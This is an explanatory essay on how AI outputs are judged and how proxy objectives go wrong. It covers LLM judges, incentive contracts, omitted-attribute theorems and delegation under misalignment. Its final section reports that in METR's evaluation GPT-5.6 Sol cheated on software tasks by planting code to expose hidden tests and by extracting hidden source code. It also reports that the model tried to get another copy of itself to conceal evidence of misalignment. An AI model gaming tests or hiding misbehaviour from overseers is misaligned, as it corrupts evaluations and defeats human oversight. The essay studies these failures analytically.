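Researchers usually test a learned judge by measuring its agreement with people. They often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language model and six human annotators each decided whether AI responses violated particular rules. The model agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons. Chance would have produced about 54% agreement, so kappa was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between pairs of human annotators.

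Language-model judges also agreed fairly often with human experts when the standard came from a community rather than a list of rules. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), three experts for each of four communities compared a model's replies with real replies from members. Together, the language-model judges matched the majority of experts in about 78% of cases.

A language model's kappa with a human expert can be close to the kappa between two experts, even if the model often misses fine distinctions on which the experts agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies what AI models do when a user disagrees with them. A language-model judge and human experts used four labels to classify what became of the model's original claim. The kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert, and 0.54 between two experts. Where the two experts agreed with each other, the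 judge gave the same label only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers reduced the label to whether the model had kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched the experts in 85.2% of these cases.

### When the judges make the same mistakes

A firm that doesn't trust one machine judge can have several vote. If their mistakes were independent, a panel would be much more reliable than any one member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven companies on datasets with 100 human labels per item. The task was mostly to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the human majority.

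If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

On the first dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9/4.13). Adding more similar judges could never raise the total above about 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time.

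The panel scored 72.0% on this dataset and its best member 71.8%. On two others, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli identified the best judge from the results, and it wasn't the same model each time. A firm that can't tell in advance which judge is best may still prefer a panel to one chosen at random.

Stronger models still make correlated errors. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading judges are more accurate than open-weight ones (models that anyone can download) on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. But errors by leading judges from different companies have a correlation of 0.42, about the same as errors by two versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one is only 0.07. By Kohli's formula, one such mixed pair provides about 1.9 independent votes, the same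 as a panel of six leading judges. A mixed panel doesn't always have the highest accuracy, though, since the weaker judges make more mistakes.

In the same study, the leading judges lose most of their accuracy advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, another preference dataset. Doing well on one set of comparisons is therefore weak evidence of good judgment on another.

### Cases unlike the training data

The hardest test is whether a system can evaluate something new. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes an attempt to teach models scientific taste, meaning a sense of which research is worth doing. Researchers trained the models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, treating the more-cited paper in each pair as the better one. Their tests include 904 pairs from 2025, after the training data ended, and 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same academic, so that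 a model can't succeed just by favouring famous names.

Sensible precautions against memory and reputation can't turn citations into a measure of value, because researchers also cite papers for being fashionable, useful as background or wrong. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes learning from where papers were published instead, on the grounds that a field's repeated choices about what to publish contain information even if individual reviewers are unreliable.

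Reviewers are unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

Kirgis and colleagues therefore found evaluators who knew the problem much better than a typical reviewer. They took questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so that no agent could find the answers online. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for the model's own use, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review its work.

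The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas, and both authors found a few minor results interesting. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and then wrote up the negative results as findings. They left more than half of the model budget unspent.

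The agents also submitted their drafts to a built-in AI reviewer. Across fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. However, it mixed the fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. In the economists' terms, the reviewer could predict much of what a critic would say but was bad at judging how much each flaw mattered.

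Even the reviewer's skill at rejecting papers is hard to judge, because both papers were poor and a system that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviewer was also too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts thought were far from acceptable.

The study covered only two research questions, so it can't measure how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Still, a second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had much the same problems. The co-authors disagree about whether the cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on early conclusions. They plan to repeat the work with newer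 models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Even a perfect prediction of what people would choose might be a poor guide to what is good for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied the difference between the two in emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

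The friend and the therapist both gave more comfort than the default. But the friend was more inclined to endorse the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame, and the therapist more often suggested another way of seeing it. A separate group of 94 adults rated the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. These adults often missed the endorsement, even with a rubric that asked about it. A majority spotted it in only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

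Training a reward model on these helpfulness ratings would give it almost no signal favoring either style. Language models given the clinicians' rubric did better. On endorsement, two of them had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the average of the two clinicians' ratings. The clinicians' kappa with each other was only 0.40, but Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the models better than the clinicians, because averaging removes some of each clinician's quirks. The two models agreed with each other even more closely, with a kappa of 0.75, which could mean that they missed the same things.

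So a system may learn to recognise what experts look for even when ordinary users overlook it. Chi and colleagues didn't follow people over time, so their study can't show whether endorsement harms anyone, and they point out that someone who has been treated unfairly may need it. The raters were also reading about other people's troubles rather than their own. To learn what helps, a system would need to know how people fared later, and somebody would have to decide whether to count their mood, their friendships or something else.

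### Values that people have not yet settled

Comparisons work best when people already know what they prefer. The woman with the job offer abroad doesn't, because she hasn't yet thought about what moving would be worth to her. If thinking would uncover an answer, a system could try to predict it. Suppose she knows that the job will be permanent and that staying is worth 6 to her, while moving is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Thinking it through herself would give her 8 on average, or 7.20 after a delay that loses her 10% of the payoff. Following a system that predicts her eventual answer with accuracy q would give her 3 + 5q on average, so she does better by following it if it is right more than 84% of the time.

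Whether a move is worth it to someone could depend on what she decides to care about, such as her career or living near her parents, and she may settle that only by making the choice. A learned system can still forecast what she will choose, but if nothing has settled what she cares about, there is not yet a correct answer about what the move is worth to her.

A system's forecast may help to determine what a person comes to value. If a woman considering a move abroad reads a forecast that people like her flourish there, she may go, put effort into her new life and come to value it. Her case would then count as a correct prediction, though she might have been just as content at home if the forecast had been the opposite. A machine that learned from many such cases could become very accurate by influencing people, and their choices alone wouldn't show whether it had predicted their preferences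 or shaped them.

### If evaluation becomes abundant

Even imperfect evaluation could change how organisations work if it became cheap enough. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, October 2026) considers this possibility. Jev is a model that TypeSafe AI designed to send scores, classifications and probabilities directly to other software. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, the economist associated with the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it.

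Hill claims that organisations will use much more machine evaluation if it becomes cheap enough, if they have many things they want to check, and if other costs, such as preparing the evidence and handling exceptions, don't outweigh the savings. He treats the company's figures for Jev's speed and cost as a vendor's claims. Better evidence comes from the software company whose engineers had to double their output, where automated review spread to most code changes.

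Cheaper evaluation could leave people with more to judge or less. Suppose a firm has 10,000 transactions and its staff check 1,000 of them. A machine then takes over, checking all 10,000 and referring the doubtful ones to the staff. They would have 500 to check if the machine refers 5%, and 1,500 if it refers 15%.

Hill distinguishes evaluation, which applies a criterion, from judgment about which criteria and evidence should count, and from the authority to commit the organisation. A machine can check every investment against a required rate of return even if no one has established that this is the right test. If a summary leaves out a crucial qualification, evaluating the summary repeatedly won't restore it.

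Others argue that people who answer for decisions will be scarce. Hill reports that West and Cosimano (2026) define the cost of judgment by accountable action under uncertainty, and expect such judgment to become relatively scarce as prediction gets cheaper. The two views are compatible, because taking responsibility for a decision can remain hard even when applying a criterion becomes easy.

The accountability argument supports holding people responsible for decisions more clearly than it supports relying on their judgment. Suppose a manager has to sign 400 machine decisions in an eight-hour day. If a proper examination takes 20 minutes, she can examine 24 and must answer for 376 that she hasn't examined. Her employer may be paying her mainly to take the blame. Hill cites Elish (2019), who shows how responsibility for the failures of complex automated systems can fall on their human operators.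 A company could also answer for mistakes by compensating the victims, without having anyone review individual decisions.

Accountability gives someone a reason to exercise judgment only if she can see the relevant evidence and change the outcome. Much of the power to change outcomes may lie in choosing which cases a person reviews. If a review costs $5 and always corrects a mistake, and a mistake costs $200, a firm should refer a case for review when the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%. If a mistake costs $50, the threshold is 10%. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how bad the mistakes are, including those in cases that no person will examine.

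## When should a system with an incomplete objective be trusted to decide?

A firm that sets a threshold for human review can weigh only the mistakes it has thought of. If an AI system pursues a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything its owner cares about, some of the harm it does won't count as a mistake. Nobody can give an AI the correct objective when a payoff is uncodable, because that requires defining the owner's aims and putting them into digital form, as Athey and colleagues point out.

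### A reward function as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract with gaps. Designers leave cases open for reasons similar to those Simon and Tirole studied in contracts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) mentions reasons for these gaps, including designers' errors, sources of value that are hard to measure, and the expense of engineering.

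Contracts between people work despite their gaps because culture and law supply the missing terms. Suppose a hotel pays a cleaner by the room, and she finds a guest's wedding ring under a bed. Her contract doesn't mention rings, but she knows she shouldn't throw it away. If she did, her employer or a court would say that keeping it safe was part of her job. An AI system rewarded for the number of clean rooms has only that number to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can connect an incomplete instruction to these outside norms as people do.

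Language models have since learned a lot about such norms from human writing, and a current one, if asked, would probably advise keeping the ring. But the cleaner also has reasons to act on what she knows, such as her conscience and the risk of losing her job. A system that can describe a norm may still break it if doing so earns more reward.

### Paying for what can be measured

People also neglect what their contracts leave out if the rest pays well enough. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

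Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a formula for how large the bonus should be. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. Let d be the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the measure is exact and the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

B₁ − dB₂

Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth 10 and an extra hour of discussion is worth 15. If each hour of preparation displaces 30 minutes of discussion, the bonus should be 2.5 per hour. If it displaces 40 minutes, the bonus should be zero, even though the measure is perfect and preparation is useful. If preparation makes discussion easier to teach, so that d is negative, the bonus should be above 10.

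In their starkest result, a home builder divides his attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and providing care and helpful advice, which she can't. An hour spent on either is equally tiring, and the job is worthless to her without any care. The best contract then pays a fixed wage, because any bonus for speed, however small, would make an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on care, and he would stop taking care altogether.

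A fixed wage works in this model because the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as the owner wishes. An AI system may not have any similar willingness. The nearest equivalent may be the penalty that keeps a language model close to the original model during training. Like a weak bonus, a heavy penalty leaves more of the system's behaviour to habits that the reward didn't create, though whether those habits include care depends on the original model.

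Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. With AI, this would mean giving the system the tasks whose value someone can code and leaving the others to people. This works only if the system can't take time, money or attention from the people's tasks to improve its own results.

### Pursuing part of what people value

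Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a system that can take from those other tasks. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person values more of each. She gives the system an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum value. The system keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that, the system could get a higher score by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes. This happens even if the system models the omitted attribute accurately and has no goal of reducing it.

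Suppose a system must divide a budget of 10 between good a, which is in its objective, and good b, which isn't. The true value of a division is √a + √b. An even split is best and gives 4.47. A split of (9, 1) gives 4.00. The system would choose (10, 0), which gives 3.16. Taking the last unit from b loses 0.84, more than the 0.47 lost by taking the previous four.

The system can raise the true value before lowering it. If it starts from (2, 8), worth 4.24, the true value rises to 4.47 over its first three steps towards a. The true value also rises and then falls in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender. The recommender's designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but its objective includes only the first two. Someone who tested such a system only briefly would conclude that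 it worked.

Leaving something out of the objective isn't always serious. If b counted for only a tenth as much, so that the true value were √a + 0.1√b, the system's choice of (10, 0) would lose less than 0.02 compared with the best split. The proof relies on b competing with a for resources. A shop that maximises its sales has some reason to treat customers well if they would otherwise stay away, so maximising sales partly protects their goodwill, even though the objective omits it.

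A further theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. The square-root example fails the second condition because b can't fall below zero, so the value never falls below 3.16. Suppose instead that the true value is 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−b) and that the system can push b below zero, as a firm can run up debts or pollute a river. An even split is worth almost 2. If b falls to −3 and a rises to 13, the value is about −18, and each further unit taken from b makes the loss nearly three times as large.

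### The return to someone who can see what is missing

Someone who sees b can stop the system before it goes too far. Her value depends on how much the system could do without her. The table starts from the even split in the square-root example.

| Units the system can move from b to a | Result without her | True value | Gain if she stops it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 4) | 4.45 | 0.02 |
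| 2 | (7, 3) | 4.38 | 0.09 |
| 4 | (9, 1) | 4.00 | 0.47 |
| 5 | (10, 0) | 3.16 | 1.31 |

A more powerful system pushes a further, so noticing the effect on b becomes more valuable, much as the earlier result showed that better forecasts make it more valuable to spot hidden costs. As with hidden costs, this depends on where the system starts. If it starts from (2, 8), she has nothing to correct until it passes the even split.

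But the hidden costs in the 2018 model have a fixed size, and hidden opportunities offset them on average. The system in the table causes the loss itself, every time, and the loss grows faster than the system's power to move resources. That power is different from accuracy, so a better fraud forecast harms b only if it also lets the system move more resources away from b.

The person may also become worse at noticing damage as the system gets stronger. Suppose she notices it 80% of the time when the system can move four units, but only 25% of the time when it can move five, perhaps because its methods are harder to follow. Her presence is then worth 0.38 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, but raising her chance of noticing by ten percentage points is worth 0.05 in the first and 0.13 in the second. A stronger system can therefore make better oversight more valuable even as the existing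 overseers contribute less.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a person who checks the system at regular intervals and can change its objective or switch it off. They assume that she sees the whole state of the world, including what she couldn't put into the objective. Even so, if the system might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that whatever the system takes from b goes into a.

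Under that assumption, she can guarantee an improvement by giving the system the attributes that matter most at the margin and updating them as circumstances change, provided she checks often enough. Suppose the system starts from (2, 8) and moves one unit a day. If she checks every three days, she can stop it at (5, 5). If she checks once a week, she first sees it at (9, 1), which is worse than where it started. She could tell it to restore b, but that won't help if the damage is permanent, as it can be when b is a reputation or a person's health.

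The other remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the system from changing anything its objective omits. Starting from (2, 5) with 3 units unspent, the system can add them to a and raise the true value from 3.65 to 4.47 without changing b, but starting from (2, 8) with nothing unspent, it can do nothing. The rule also requires the system to recognise everything it mustn't change, which they expect to be hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

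### Losses that leave no record

The person who oversees a system may see only its results. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies this problem for a government that taxes income while AI assistants choose how much people work.

Suppose two women each have an assistant that accepts shifts for them, and each earns $800 for a 40-hour week. The first would have chosen those hours herself. The second would have preferred 30, but her assistant accepted extra shifts because that benefits the platform that runs it. If a small tax increase leads each assistant to cut an hour, then, leaving aside the tax itself, the first woman loses almost nothing, since she was close to indifferent about her last hour, and the second is somewhat better off. The government sees the same income and the same response from both women, so it can't tell from its records which one benefited.

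Zhang and colleagues also had five AI models choose from a menu that listed weekly hours, income after tax, unmet need, fatigue and an overall score. When told to act faithfully, every model picked the option with the highest score in every run. When the instructions added a conflicting objective, Claude mostly kept to the highest score, GLM mostly chose lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly chose higher ones, and Qwen sometimes chose lower and sometimes higher. So knowing how one model went wrong wasn't enough to predict how another would.

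The models also agreed much less with the intended ranking when they received a formula for the score instead of the scores themselves. So even a complete written objective is not enough if the system applies it badly. But the researchers invented both the scores and the conflict, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real assistants work against their users.

### When a misaligned system is still worth using

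People often delegate to someone whose interests differ from theirs. An investor may pay an adviser's fees because she expects to earn more with him than without him. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when delegating to an AI makes sense for the same reason. They consider how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the user's, and its reach, the range of decisions and options open to it.

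Handing over every possible decision requires almost perfect alignment. If the user learned the system's exact beliefs and objective, she would have to agree with its preferences. Otherwise, they would rank some pair of options in opposite orders, and she would do better to make that choice herself.

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob has better information, because he learns one value that isn't in the box. If he shared her aims, he would get her 2.33. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, so he sometimes opens it when she wouldn't want him to and sometimes refuses when she would. With Bob deciding, she gets 1.92. His misalignment loses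 her 0.42, slightly more than the 0.33 she would have gained from his information. (The published calculation leaves out two of Bob's successes, but the verdict stands.)

In Herrmann and colleagues' example of reach, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Alice faces one of three boxes, and deciding well is worth 0.67 to her on average. Bob faces one of five, and the two extra boxes never contain a loss, so his decisions are worth 1.90. Alice should be willing to pay Bob up to 1.23 per decision to decide for her, even though the fee sets his interests against hers. They add that she could gain by delegating even to someone who wanted to harm her, if his worst option were better for her than her own best one.

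In another example, they wrongly conclude that Alice should hire Bob to decide whether to open a box. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice would leave it shut and get nothing. For a $50 fee, Bob, who is averse to risk, would learn one value that isn't in the box and then decide. His decisions would earn her about $23 on average before the fee, so hiring him would lose her about $27. The error comes from their scoring method, which credits Bob with the losses he avoids and treats the fee as making every box worse, so by that method Alice should pay him $50 even if he never opened a box.

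The result about reach also applies to the square-root example. A person who cares about both goods gets 4.47 from a budget of 10. A system whose objective includes only a needs a budget of 20 to get the same value, so it is the better choice when its budget is more than 20, even though it leaves b at zero.

The user may not know whether a system's objective includes b. Suppose the system has a budget of 15. It achieves a payoff of 5.48 if its objective includes both goods and 3.87 if it omits b. The user would achieve 4.47 by deciding herself, so she should use the system as long as the chance that its objective omits b is below about 63%.

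The answer is very different when b has a low floor. Suppose the value is 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−b), and a system that ignores b would push b to −3. The person already achieves almost 2, the upper limit, so the system's larger budget adds only about 0.01 even if the system values both goods. If it ignores b, the value falls to about −18. She should therefore use the system only if the chance that it ignores b is below about 1 in 1,600. A larger budget can make up for misalignment when the worst loss is small compared with the possible gain, but in this case no budget would be large enough.

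Herrmann and colleagues assume that the user and the system both hold consistent probabilities and maximise expected utility, though they say this rarely describes real AI systems. For their formal results about particular kinds of decision, they also restrict each choice to accepting or refusing a gamble. The user must also be able to say how likely various decisions are to arise and what each result would be worth to her. Valuing the results is the original difficulty when payoffs are uncodable, so she needs judgment about b to decide whether to delegate, even if she never uses it on an individual case afterwards.

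She could instead try the system and see how it does. Herrmann and colleagues model this as a repeated choice between deciding herself and delegating, and in their preliminary simulations the user learns which works better. They warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Trial and error also fails if the results she observes leave out b, because she would then learn to prefer the system that scores best on a.

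### When the measure of success is in doubt

A recent test of a leading AI model shows how far measured success can differ from the success people wanted. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks in June 2026 to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

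METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the final tests would check. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

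The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first estimate suggests that the model would finish a 40-hour job less than half the time, while the other two suggest that it would finish one at least half the time. METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the suite has few long tasks. After METR expanded it in January 2026, 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR believes, from other benchmark results and the general trend, that the model's abilities in software and research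 are not far beyond those of its leading rivals.

In the earlier example's terms, passing the tests is a and solving the problem as intended is b. METR's usual rule adds only the detectable part of b to the score, so cheating that nobody notices still counts as success. The task had disallowed some of the strategies, so in those cases the gap was in what the test could check rather than in the instructions, much as a contract clause is of little use if nobody can prove a breach.

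The results don't show why the model cheated. METR thinks that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as on the model's own tendencies. The evidence fits the explanation that the model learned to pursue scores in training, but METR didn't test it.

METR found the visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to hide them. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

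Suppose there is a 70% chance, before a test, that a new model cheats openly, a 20% chance that it doesn't cheat and a 10% chance that it cheats without getting caught. A clean result rules out open cheating. The chance that the model doesn't cheat rises from 20% to two-thirds, but the chance that it cheats undetected also rises, from 10% to one-third. More tests of the same sort wouldn't change these odds, because both kinds of model would pass them.

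Outsiders have few ways to find out more. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says the review led to no changes it considered problematic. It also says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. According to METR, checking whether a model has merely become better at evading its monitors would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a test before release doesn't provide.
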